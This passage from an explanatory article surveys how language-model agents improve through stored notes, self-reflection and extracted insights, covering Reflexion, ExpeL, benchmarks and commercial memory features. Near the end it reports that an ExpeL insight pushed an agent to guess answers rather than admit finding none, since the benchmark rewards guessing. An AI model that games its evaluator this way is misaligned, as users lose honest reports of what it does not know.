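# Learning from stored experience and self-reflection in deployed language-model agents

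## How a deployed agent can learn while its model stays fixed

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a goal over many steps. The model reads an instruction, chooses an action such as running a command or clicking a link, reads the result and chooses again. Companies use these agents to repair software, answer customers and process paperwork. The model's abilities come from billions of numerical weights, which are set during training and usually stay fixed after release. An agent that takes forty steps to work out an awkward request will therefore take about as many the next time it gets the same request.

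A deployed agent can learn while its model's weights stay fixed by changing the text that the model reads. The agent writes notes about past tasks, keeps them in a file or database, and retrieves some of them when a new task begins. These notes form its experience store. In Reflexion (2023), an early version of this method, an agent comments on its own failed attempt and reads the comment before trying again. This takes fewer resources than retraining the model on what its agents encounter in use. According to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), retraining requires training infrastructure and new evaluation and safety checks for every update, and the model may lose old abilities as it gains new ones.

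How much such notes can improve an agent is still an open question. The agent might perform far better after a thousand tasks than after a hundred, or no better, or worse because bad notes have accumulated. Improvement on one type of task may also not transfer to other types.

### Agents, episodes and trajectories

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, reusable artifacts (memories, instructions, small programs) and a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and handles retries. The agent acts on an environment, such as a code repository, a website or a bank's database. An experience store is one of the artifacts, so it can grow and change the agent's behaviour while the model and harness stay the same.

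An episode is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final result. It ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of its budget of steps or money. The trajectory is the full record of the episode: observations, reasoning and actions in order. The same survey gives a toy example in which a coding agent has to make a program work with a new release of a library. The agent traces a failing test to a function that the new release has dropped, and replaces it everywhere with its apparent successor. One targeted test passes, but the full set of tests reveals new failures. The agent undoes the change, writes a small wrapper around the new function and reruns all the tests, which now pass. Most of that trajectory is useless for work on a different program, but the pattern of making a narrow fix and then running the full set of tests could help elsewhere.

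A model has no access to earlier trajectories unless the harness supplies them, and its context window limits how much text it can take in at once. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the conflict between this limited window and a growing history as the starting point of agent memory. It sorts memory systems by how much they transform the trajectories. Some keep them nearly unchanged, some correct and condense each one, and some draw general rules from many.

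Even text that fits in the context window adds processing, because the harness usually resends it at every step. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), from a team at IBM, reports that a set of 191 stored guidelines increased the amount of text processed per task by 78%.

Remembering a fact differs from reusing experience. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with quadratic equations. An assistant with good recall can repeat the solutions of an equation it has met before, while an agent that reuses experience applies the quadratic formula to a new one.

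### The learning loop

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, give a notation for learning from stored experience that fits most methods. The store begins empty, S(0) = ∅. When task t arrives, the agent attempts it with the store that earlier tasks have left behind, S(t−1). The agent or an outside checker judges the result. A model then reads the trajectory together with the verdict, writes down what seems worth keeping, and an update rule produces the next store:

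S(t) = EVOLVE(S(t−1), τ(t))

Here τ(t) is the trajectory of task t with its verdict attached. The update can simply append an entry to a file, or it can merge, shorten or discard entries. Wei and colleagues divide reading into two steps. The agent first searches the store for entries relevant to the new task, then works them into the model's input text.

Jayaram and colleagues describe one cycle of the loop in watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for business assistants. An assistant had to file an expense claim with a receipt in HEIC, an image format that needed conversion. It tried to submit the claim before converting the receipt, called the submission tool twice and took 13 steps. The system derived a guideline from that trajectory to convert unsupported receipts before submission. Later, another employee's claim had a TIFF receipt. The assistant retrieved the guideline, converted the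 file, submitted once and finished in 10 steps. This is a single case with two different inputs, so the three-step reduction doesn't measure how well the method works.

What an agent can learn depends largely on how it finds out whether it succeeded. In their benchmark experiments, Jayaram and colleagues used the benchmark's own evaluator, and Wei and colleagues also give their agents a correctness signal. The agents in *AgentStream* never see a right answer and must judge themselves from execution results and their own reflection. Tablan and colleagues compare two levels of outside feedback, a single bit (right or wrong) and a full correction after a failure. With only the bit, their agent may record what to avoid after a failed task, but may not assert a remedy it cannot check. This restriction is sensible because a false lesson in S(t) stays in every later store until something removes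 it.

### Gain over no memory

To find out what the store contributes, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks without it. Yan and colleagues define the gain as

Gain = Perf(M, Q, S) − Perf(M, Q, ∅)

where M is the fixed model, Q the tasks, S the store as it develops, and Perf the score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. A negative gain means that the stored experience does harm.

Subtracting each agent's score without memory can change how two methods compare. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the IBM agent solved 89.3% of 168 test tasks using its guidelines. ACE, a rival method that keeps its lessons in one growing document, reached 80.4% with the same model. But ACE ran inside a differently prompted agent, which solved 72.0% without any memory, compared with 79.8% for IBM's. The gains were therefore close, at 9.5 percentage points for IBM's guidelines and 8.4 for ACE.

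These figures also vary by chance. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse, although the total number solved barely changed. They now treat a difference of fewer than about five tasks, or three percentage points, as noise.

### Retrying, training first, and learning on a stream

Gains are measured in different experimental settings. In the retry setting, the agent attempts a task, is told whether it succeeded, writes a note and attempts the same task again. Repetition alone raises the chance of success. An agent that solves a task in 30% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in four attempts about 76% of the time, even if it learns nothing. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore includes a control agent that has the same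 first attempt and the same number of attempts but keeps its initial memory throughout. Only the difference between the two agents' results can be attributed to the notes.

Other experiments separate training tasks from test tasks. The IBM team ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on AppWorld's training and development tasks, drew 290 lessons from 147 trajectories, and merged them into 191 guidelines before testing the agent. The model's weights never changed, so "training" here means gathering text. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) similarly presents labelled examples before unseen inputs, and argues that this counts as learning because behaviour changes through accumulated experience. This design cleanly tests whether lessons carry over to new tasks, but it cannot show what happens when the agent keeps writing lessons for months.

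Testing an agent on a stream of tasks comes closer to deployment. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), tasks arrive one by one, the store starts empty, and the agent has no right answers to learn from. Yan and colleagues use a more varied mix, with 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. They run these tasks in three ways: with a separate store for each benchmark, with one store carried through the benchmarks in a fixed order, and with one store for all 300 tasks in shuffled order. The average gain was about one percentage point in all three.

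Some studies mix the settings. Tablan and colleagues gave an agent the same 97 simulated banking requests in four successive rounds, keeping the memory store throughout. Without memory, success stayed flat from round to round. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate over all four rounds was 39.7% with corrections after failures, against 24.8% without memory. Each correction contains the verified sequence of actions for a task that returns in the next round, so the rise partly reflects recall of an answer. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

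### Four shapes of the gain

An average doesn't show how the gain changes over time. In the invented numbers below, each entry is the gain in percentage points over a block of 100 tasks, and every row averages six points.

| Shape | Tasks 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 | 401–500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Compounding | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Levelling off | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Rising, then falling | 5 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
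| Flat | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the compounding row, earlier lessons help the agent produce better later ones. Yan and colleagues suggest this might happen because solved tasks yield good material for lessons, and those lessons help the agent solve more tasks, which yield better material. A rising row does not prove compounding. An agent that adds one sound lesson for each new kind of problem will also improve as its lessons cover more of the problems it receives, even if no lesson helped produce another.

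The gain levels off once the store covers the mistakes that keep recurring, or once the remaining tasks are too hard for the model whatever notes it has. It can then fall if the store fills up with poor or repetitive entries. In the IBM trajectories, several tasks each produced a separate note recording the same discovery about interfaces that return results page by page. If the agent retrieves only the ten closest entries, copies of one lesson can take the place of nine others.

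A flat gain may be well above zero if a few early lessons provide all the benefit, or zero if the agent makes no use of what it has stored. IBM's test of the model GLM-5 found no gain, with 87.5% of tasks solved both with and without its 72 guidelines, though this was a single test after training, not a stream of tasks.

Telling these shapes apart requires running the no-memory agent on the same tasks in each block. Otherwise, a series of easy tasks at the end of the stream will look like learning.

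### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Many benchmarks were designed for agents to attempt each task separately. Researchers turn these into streams by giving an agent the tasks one after another and keeping its store from each task to the next. Eight benchmarks recur in this field.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Carry out household chores in a simulated home through text commands, such as cleaning a plate and putting it away |
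| ScienceWorld | Perform elementary-school science experiments in a text-based simulation |
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a written request in a simulated online shop |
| WebArena | Complete errands on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service |
| Mind2Web | Choose the next click or entry in tasks that people have recorded on real websites |
| AppWorld | Write Python code to do everyday jobs across nine simulated apps with 457 programming interfaces; 750 tasks |
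| SWE-bench Verified | Locate and repair real faults in open-source software |
| ARC-AGI | In its first two versions, infer the rule behind a puzzle of coloured grids from a few examples |

AppWorld gives an authoritative pass or fail for every task. Jayaram and colleagues point out that a company's production logs rarely do. A commercial agent therefore has to learn from weaker signals.

### Memory in commercial agents

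Several companies already sell agents with an experience store. Jayaram and colleagues name IBM's own products and Anthropic's "dreaming", a feature of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for building and running agents. Anthropic announced the feature at a developer conference on May 6, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026).

Dreaming builds on a simpler memory feature. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the agents keep their memories as files, which several agents can share and developers can inspect, export or roll back. Over many sessions these files collect duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation describes how a Claude model cleans them up. The model reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It then writes a separate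 new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding new insights. The job takes minutes to a few hours and leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

Dreaming is still a research preview, and the documentation gives no measurement of its effect. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that one customer, Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. Readers can infer little about dreaming's contribution from that figure without knowing the tasks, the starting rate or what was compared.

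Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a related feature. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a background process that waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then turns useful parts of it into local files covering preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls. Users have to switch the feature on, and OpenAI advises them to use ordinary project documentation for rules that must always apply.

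Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, stores facts of lasting use, such as a version number that must match in three files, with references to the lines of code that support them. Before using a fact later, the agent checks those lines and can store a corrected version if the code has changed. GitHub (2026) tested this memory with developers at work and reports that they merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it did not. With memory, positive feedback on Copilot's code review comments rose from 75% to 77%. GitHub was testing its own product, but the test had a comparison group and real users. It only compared having memory with not having it, so it doesn't show whether the benefit grows as a repository accumulates memories. GitHub limits that accumulation by deleting memories that go unused for 28 days.

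## Reflecting on a failed attempt before trying the same task again

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) proposed Reflexion as an alternative to conventional reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights in response to success and failure. Reflexion is a simple form of the learning loop because its notes only have to help with the task that produced them.

### The Actor, the Evaluator and the note

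Reflexion has three components. The Actor is a language model that attempts the task. The Evaluator scores the attempt, and can be a fixed rule, a comparison with the correct answer, a set of program tests or another language model. The Self-Reflection model writes the reflection, a note on why the attempt went as it did and what to do differently. Each trial runs as follows:

1. The Actor reads the task and any stored notes, then acts until the trial ends. This produces the trajectory τ(t).
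2. The Evaluator computes a score, r(t) = M(τ(t)), where M is the Evaluator. If the score counts as a success, the process stops.
3. Otherwise the Self-Reflection model reads τ(t), r(t) and the earlier notes, and writes a new note.
4. The harness adds the note to memory, resets the environment and starts the next trial.

The memory usually holds only the last one to three notes, so that the prompt still fits in the model's context window.

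Writing a useful note is hard because the score covers the whole trajectory. When an attempt of perhaps thirty actions fails, the Self-Reflection model has to identify which action caused the failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

An example from ALFWorld, the simulated household, shows that a note can help even when its explanation of the failure is wrong. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, then finds a mug on desk 1. The description of desk 1 also lists a lamp, but the agent takes the mug to desk 2 to look for one. Although desk 2 has no lamp, the agent writes that it has found one, tries twice to switch it on, and fails.

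In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. In the second trial it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. It again takes the mug first, so the order of the search was not the problem. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, which would not help in any other room.

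### The original results

Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 134 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-3 as the Actor. The simulator signals when a task is complete. A simple rule marked an attempt as failed if the agent repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. The agent solved 130 tasks over 12 trials. A control agent that started over without writing notes stopped improving between trials 6 and 7, and Shinn and colleagues reported a 22-percentage-point advantage for Reflexion.

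The figure of 130 is cumulative. A task counts as solved if the agent completes it in any of the 12 trials, so the result doesn't mean the agent would complete 97% of such tasks on the first try.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the reported gain was about 20 points. Gains for individual models and prompting methods ranged from 12 to 25 points on 100 questions. GPT-4 with access to Wikipedia search, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Each answer was checked against the correct one, and the agent tried again only if they differed. It gave up on a question after three failures in a row.

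Such a check can reveal the answer when a question has only two options, because ruling out one leaves the other. One example in the paper's appendix asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Doherty and is told this is incorrect. It then answers Craig, which passes the check, even though the agent now counts seven bands for each man in its reasoning.

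On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, Reflexion with GPT-4 solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. The agent wrote up to six tests for each problem and used them, rather than an answer key, to decide whether to revise its program before submitting it.

This method depends on how well the agent's own tests catch errors. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77%, three points below GPT-4 alone. About 16% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. A much weaker model, StarChat-beta, solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion.

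Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, isolate the effect of the written reflection. In the first, the agent answered 100 HotpotQA questions with the relevant Wikipedia text provided. Showing it the trajectory of its last attempt improved accuracy, and adding a written reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 points. The reflection therefore contributed something that the raw trajectory did not, although the gain amounts to only eight questions.

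The second ablation used 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% alone, 60% with tests but no reflection, 52% with reflection but no tests, and 68% with both. Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke some working programs.

### Correcting an answer without outside feedback

The drop to 52% foreshadowed a wider dispute about whether models can correct themselves at all without help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In one version the experimenters stopped the process once the answer was correct, while in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The HotpotQA questions were the same 100 that Shinn and colleagues had used.

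| GPT-4, % correct | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | One revision, no outside feedback | Two revisions, no outside feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The reason for the difference is simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Then

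change in accuracy = (1 − p)f − pb

If revision stops once the answer is correct, the chance of breaking a right answer (b) is zero, so accuracy can only rise or stay the same. Otherwise, revision helps only if f/b is greater than p/(1 − p), where f is the chance of fixing a wrong answer and p is the initial accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time must be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. For GPT-4, which scored 95.5% on GSM8K, the ratio must exceed 21. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning well enough to achieve this.

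Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier gains from revision came from better instructions. In one writing task, GPT-3.5 had to use 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised the share it included from 53% to 61%. But the original prompt had not clearly asked for all of them. When they added that request, the first draft included 82%, and revision reduced this to 75%.

Newer models do better, mainly where they can check an answer themselves. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four companies without outside feedback. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability problems, which ask for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Such a combination is hard to find but easy to check by putting the values into the formula. Accuracy rose from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97%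 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Across all the models, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of these problems.

The results were weaker on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions whose answers are much harder to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.2% to 35.4%. It corrected 16% of its wrong answers and made 27% of its right answers wrong, but its score still rose because it had started with far more wrong answers than right ones. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reflection on HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty similarly tended to help when most of a model's candidate answers were wrong, and often did harm when at least half were right.

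Reasoning models already check and revise their work before answering, so they may gain less from another round of revision. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal benefits for DeepSeek-V3, which it groups with the reasoning models, and attributes this to correction the model already performs. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with sampling more answers, so some of their gains may come from the extra computation.

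Huang and colleagues' claim therefore no longer holds for language models in general. Their explanation has held up better, since revision still depends on telling right answers from wrong ones. Telling them apart is a practical problem for deployed agents, which often have no answer key or reliable test. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by using reflection only during training, where feedback was available, and training the model on the corrected attempts.

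### Reflection compared with plain retrying

Even with a dependable check, extra attempts alone can raise the score, so the fair comparison is with an agent that retries without notes.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared simple retrying with Reflexion and other elaborate agents on HumanEval. The simplest agents called the model again whenever its program failed the example tests supplied with the problem. One of them, "warming", also raised the randomness of the model's output a little with each try. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent tested, and Reflexion cost over 50% more to run. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection would be more useful on harder programming tasks.

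In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeated the ALFWorld and HotpotQA experiments with GPT-4o-mini and tested newer models on two added benchmarks, MiniWoB and WebShop. MiniWoB consists of small web-page tasks, and WebShop is the simulated shop on which Shinn and colleagues had abandoned Reflexion after four trials without improvement. Both agents shared a first attempt, and each had up to six attempts in total, or five on HotpotQA.

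| Benchmark | Model | Solved by plain retrying (%) | Solved with Reflexion (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 |
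| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 |

Only the 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is clearly larger than chance would explain, with a 95% interval from 8 to 25 points. The models tested are small and inexpensive, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones. The number of trials was equal, but Reflexion needs extra computation to write its notes.

These gains are much smaller than the original ones, largely because the control agents improved more by simply retrying. In the 2023 HotpotQA experiment, plain retrying solved none of the questions that the agent had failed at first. In the 2026 version, it raised the score from 36% to 50%.

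Bai and colleagues also ran the agent on ALFWorld with the notes shown in some trials and withheld in others. The agent exactly repeated an earlier sequence of actions in about 11% of later trials with notes, and in 38% without them. The notes therefore made it try something different more often, but most of the new sequences also failed. Reflexion solved 15 ALFWorld tasks that plain retrying did not, but failed 13 that plain retrying solved.

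A wrong diagnosis can make the agent repeat a bad approach that it might have dropped in a fresh attempt. On one WebShop task, an agent with notes failed all six attempts, while the agent without notes chose a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found a similar tendency on an open-ended task. Reflection improved every tested model's pass rate, but about 85% of the attempts after reflection repeated the original type of failure.

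Small programming models have the same difficulty with their own code. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), models that saw their failed program often produced a nearly identical one. Reflection reduced this copying but didn't make up for it. A model with 1.5 billion weights had a success rate 6.1 points lower with reflection than when it started from scratch. A model with 7 billion weights did equally well with both methods, but generated 2.5 times as much text with reflection.

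To counter this, Bai and colleagues had the model list several possible plans after a failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. Their method scored higher than plain retrying in all six MiniWoB and WebShop settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, though the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could have been due to chance.

### When the feedback names the mistake

Reflection has a much clearer advantage when the agent learns what went wrong, not just that it failed. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to write programs for planning problems such as packing, routing and scheduling. Each program had to use a prescribed method that splits a large problem into smaller ones. Each model attempted 81 problems, and 119 of the 972 first attempts failed. One retry with reflection fixed 94 of those failures, while one fresh retry fixed 67. After up to ten attempts, the totals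 were 117 and 110, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed.

Success on the next attempt varied widely with the kind of feedback. A language-model judge read each program and explained in writing any departure from the prescribed method. After such an explanation, the next attempt with reflection met every requirement in 41 of 44 cases. When the program's solution was valid but not good enough, the feedback was only that it had to improve, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. The two kinds of failure may also differ in difficulty, so the feedback may not explain the whole gap.

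Much of reflection's early lead came from Claude Sonnet 5 correcting one mistake. In a problem about cutting stock material into pieces, its program found a solution that used 87 stock pieces and labeled it optimal without proving that no better one existed. After the judge explained the error, the program in the next attempt returned the same 87 pieces but checked for a proof before labeling the solution optimal. Without reflection, Claude Sonnet 5 made the same mistake in all ten attempts, so retrying alone did not help.

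If the experiment had accepted such unproven claims, reflection's lead after one retry would have fallen from 27 problems to 8. Only the agents that reflected saw their previous program, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure the effect of seeing it separately from the effect of reflecting.

*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024), an earlier experiment, also found that the content of a note matters. Notes containing explanations or worked solutions helped more than a bare instruction to retry. The experimenters had removed the answers from these notes, but the explanations still pointed towards them, so such a gain partly measures how much the feedback reveals about the task.

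### Notes that serve only one task

In all these experiments, the notes disappear once the agent solves the task or runs out of attempts. Bai and colleagues clear the memory before each new case. Reflexion's learning curve on ALFWorld tracks repeated attempts at the same household chores, so its success there is no evidence that an agent would do better on its hundredth chore than on its first.

In MiniWoB, each retry presents a new version of the same type of task, so a note has to be useful beyond the case that produced it. Reflexion's effect there ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.4, and none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from chance. Plain retrying already solved more than 80% of the cases, which left little room for improvement.

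Discarding the notes can waste a lesson that applies to other tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed 26 of its 36 first attempts at one class of problems in *DecompGym* because of the same unproven claim. The correction it received on the cutting problem might have prevented many of the other failures, but each problem began with an empty memory. ExpeL, a later method, uses Reflexion's retries to gather successes and failures, then searches them for rules that an agent can apply to new tasks.

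## Extracting general insights from many tasks

Insights are general rules in plain language that the ExpeL agent draws from its training tasks. The *ExpeL* paper (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the agent to a student who works through practice problems and then gets one attempt at each exam question. The experiments, run in July and August 2023, used models that are now old, but several later methods build on ExpeL's design.

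### How ExpeL finds and keeps insights

In the first stage, the agent attempts each training task with Reflexion, retrying up to three times. It stores all the trajectories, including the failures, in a pool. Retrying gives the agent more successes to learn from and produces both failed and successful attempts at the same task.

In the second stage, GPT-4 reads the pool in small batches, along with the current list of insights, which starts empty. The first batches each pair a failure with a success on the same task, so the model can look for the actions that made the difference. The later batches contain up to eight successes from different tasks, or four on WebShop, and the model looks for good practices that they share. After each batch, it can change the list with four operations:

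- ADD a new insight that is very different from the existing ones.
- EDIT an insight to make it more general or otherwise improve it.
- UPVOTE an insight that is strongly relevant.
- DOWNVOTE an insight that seems wrong or duplicates another.

The model may perform at most four operations per batch, and only one on any existing insight. Zhao and colleagues instruct it to write rules that apply generally, without mentioning the trials they came from.

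A new insight starts with a count of two. Each upvote or edit adds one and each downvote subtracts one:

count = 2 + upvotes + edits − downvotes

The program deletes an insight when its count reaches zero. This is meant to remove bad lessons, since even a successful trajectory can contain poor decisions.

The table below follows one insight through five batches. The final wording resembles an insight that Zhao and colleagues published for ALFWorld, but the earlier wording and the votes are invented.

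| Batch | Operation | Insight after the operation | Count |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Failed and successful searches for a pan | ADD | Look for pans on the stove | 2 |
| Another pair, in which the pan was in a cabinet | DOWNVOTE | Unchanged | 1 |
| Failed and successful searches for a mug | EDIT | Look for an item where people normally use it | 2 |
| Eight successes from different tasks | UPVOTE | Unchanged | 3 |
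| Eight more successes | DOWNVOTE, as similar to another insight | Unchanged | 2 |

If the third batch had brought a second downvote, the program would have deleted the insight before the model could make it more general.

An insight's count shows how often GPT-4 approved of it while reading old trajectories. The agent has not yet tried the insight on a new task, so a rule that sounds sensible but doesn't help can still get votes. GPT-4 never votes on insights added in the last batch. Some duplicates also remain. Two of the 13 insights in the published HotpotQA list give nearly the same advice about keeping a separate record of each item in a comparison.

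In the third stage, the agent gets one attempt at each new task. Its prompt contains the whole list of insights and the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks, up to six on HotpotQA and two on ALFWorld or WebShop. The system finds these trajectories by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each task description.

### Results on HotpotQA, ALFWorld and WebShop

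Zhao and colleagues used 100 HotpotQA questions, 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 WebShop tasks. They had the agent practise on half of each set, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. GPT-3.5 chose the actions. The agent without memory used the same model with ReAct, a prompting method that alternates written reasoning with actions.

| Benchmark | No memory | Insights only | Retrieved trajectories only | Both |
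|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA, % correct | 28 | 36 | 31 | 39 |
| ALFWorld, % solved | 40 | 50 | 55 | 59 |
| WebShop, average score from 0 to 1 | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.670 | 0.701 |

The WebShop score measures how closely the purchased product matches the request, and it improved only slightly. Zhao and colleagues describe insights and trajectories as synergistic, but the evidence for that is weak. On HotpotQA, the combined gain of 11 points equals the sum of the two separate gains. On ALFWorld, the combined gain is 19 points, less than the sum of the separate gains of 10 and 15, so the benefits of the two kinds of memory partly overlap. The combined gain exceeds the sum only on WebShop, where all the differences are small.

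Insights helped more with answering questions, and trajectories helped more with household chores. ALFWorld accepts only certain commands, and a past success shows which ones work. One type of task requires the agent to pick up an object and then switch on a lamp. The agent without memory never solved any of these tasks. In one attempt, it found a mug and switched on a lamp. It tried to open the mug, look inside it and lift it, but never managed to pick it up.

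Insights alone didn't help with this type of task. The published list's advice for examining an object is to interact with it physically, which is too vague to suggest the right commands. The agent solved 17% of these tasks with trajectories alone and 39% with both kinds of memory.

Heating tasks followed a similar pattern. The list includes advice to use a microwave for heating, but the agent solved only 12% of these tasks with insights alone, compared with 13% without memory. Trajectories raised the success rate to 43%. On cleaning tasks, however, insights alone raised success from 61% to 87%, and adding trajectories reduced it to 74%. These percentages are rough because the 134 tasks are divided into six types, averaging about 22 tasks each.

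With one attempt per task, ExpeL did about as well as Reflexion did with retries. On HotpotQA, ExpeL answered 39% of questions correctly, and Reflexion reached 40% after three retries. On ALFWorld, ExpeL solved 59% of tasks and Reflexion 54%. This is useful for deployed agents, which often can't restart a task after a mistake.

When ExpeL could retry the ALFWorld tasks it had failed, its success rate reached 64.2% after three retries. The agent that started without memory could also retry, and ExpeL's lead over it fell from 19 points on the first attempt to 10.

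The memory also made the prompts longer. ExpeL processed about 4,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per HotpotQA question, compared with 1,300 without memory. The agent took roughly the same number of actions with and without memory on both HotpotQA and ALFWorld, so shorter episodes did not offset the extra text.

### What the insights depend on

To find out where the benefit came from, Zhao and colleagues varied how ExpeL obtained its insights for HotpotQA.

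| Source of the insights | % correct |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4, from trajectories | 39 |
| GPT-3.5, from trajectories | 32 |
| Researchers, after studying the agent's mistakes | 32 |
| GPT-4, from trajectories and Reflexion's notes | 29 |

On HotpotQA, retrieved trajectories without insights gave 31%. Adding insights raised this by only about one point when GPT-3.5 both acted and extracted the insights. The gain was clear only in the standard version, where a stronger model extracted them from the weaker model's work, so most of their value on HotpotQA depended on the stronger model.

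Adding Reflexion's notes to the trajectories removed the benefit, perhaps because some notes contained false explanations. A wrong diagnosis does more damage when it becomes a rule for every later task than when it affects one retry. The result for the handwritten rules is less informative because it comes from a single list of ten rules, many about using the search tool correctly, and other researchers might have written a better list.

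The insights also helped only when they came from practice. When GPT-4 extracted them only from the few worked examples in the agent's original prompt, the agent did no better than it did without memory. Insights from practice without retries improved performance, and insights from practice with retries improved it more, though retries increased both the number of successes and the number of useful comparisons.

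A separate experiment on ALFWorld tested how the choice of example trajectories affects performance. The agent succeeded on 59% of tasks when given successful trajectories from similar tasks, but on only 42.5% when given random successful ones. It had reached 50% with insights alone, so poorly chosen examples can cancel the benefit of the insights.

Some insights may raise a benchmark score without making the agent more reliable. One HotpotQA insight is to review earlier search results when further searches fail, because they may already contain the answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this insight led the agent to give a likely answer when it would otherwise have reported finding none. Asked which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" had led to victory in 1939, the agent guessed the Oklahoma Sooners because its searches had turned up only one player, and the guess was correct.

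HotpotQA's scoring gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing can only help an agent's score. A customer or an accountant might prefer an agent that reports when it finds no answer. The extraction model learns what counts as success from the evaluator, so its insights can include ways of scoring well that users would not want.

ExpeL's effect also varies with the model. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExpHarness*, tested it on ten sets of questions, mathematics problems and programming exercises. ExpeL raised the average score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 60.4% to 74.5%, but a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 51.9% without memory and 51.5% with ExpeL.

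That unchanged average combines large gains and losses. The smaller model improved from 60% to 80% on one set of school mathematics problems but fell from 38% to 23% on harder mathematics. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, both models solved 43.6% of problems without memory. ExpeL reduced this to 20.5% for the smaller model and 35.9% for the larger one. Feng and colleagues were comparing ExpeL with their own method and may have put less effort into adapting ExpeL.

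### Separate tips for successes, recoveries and failures

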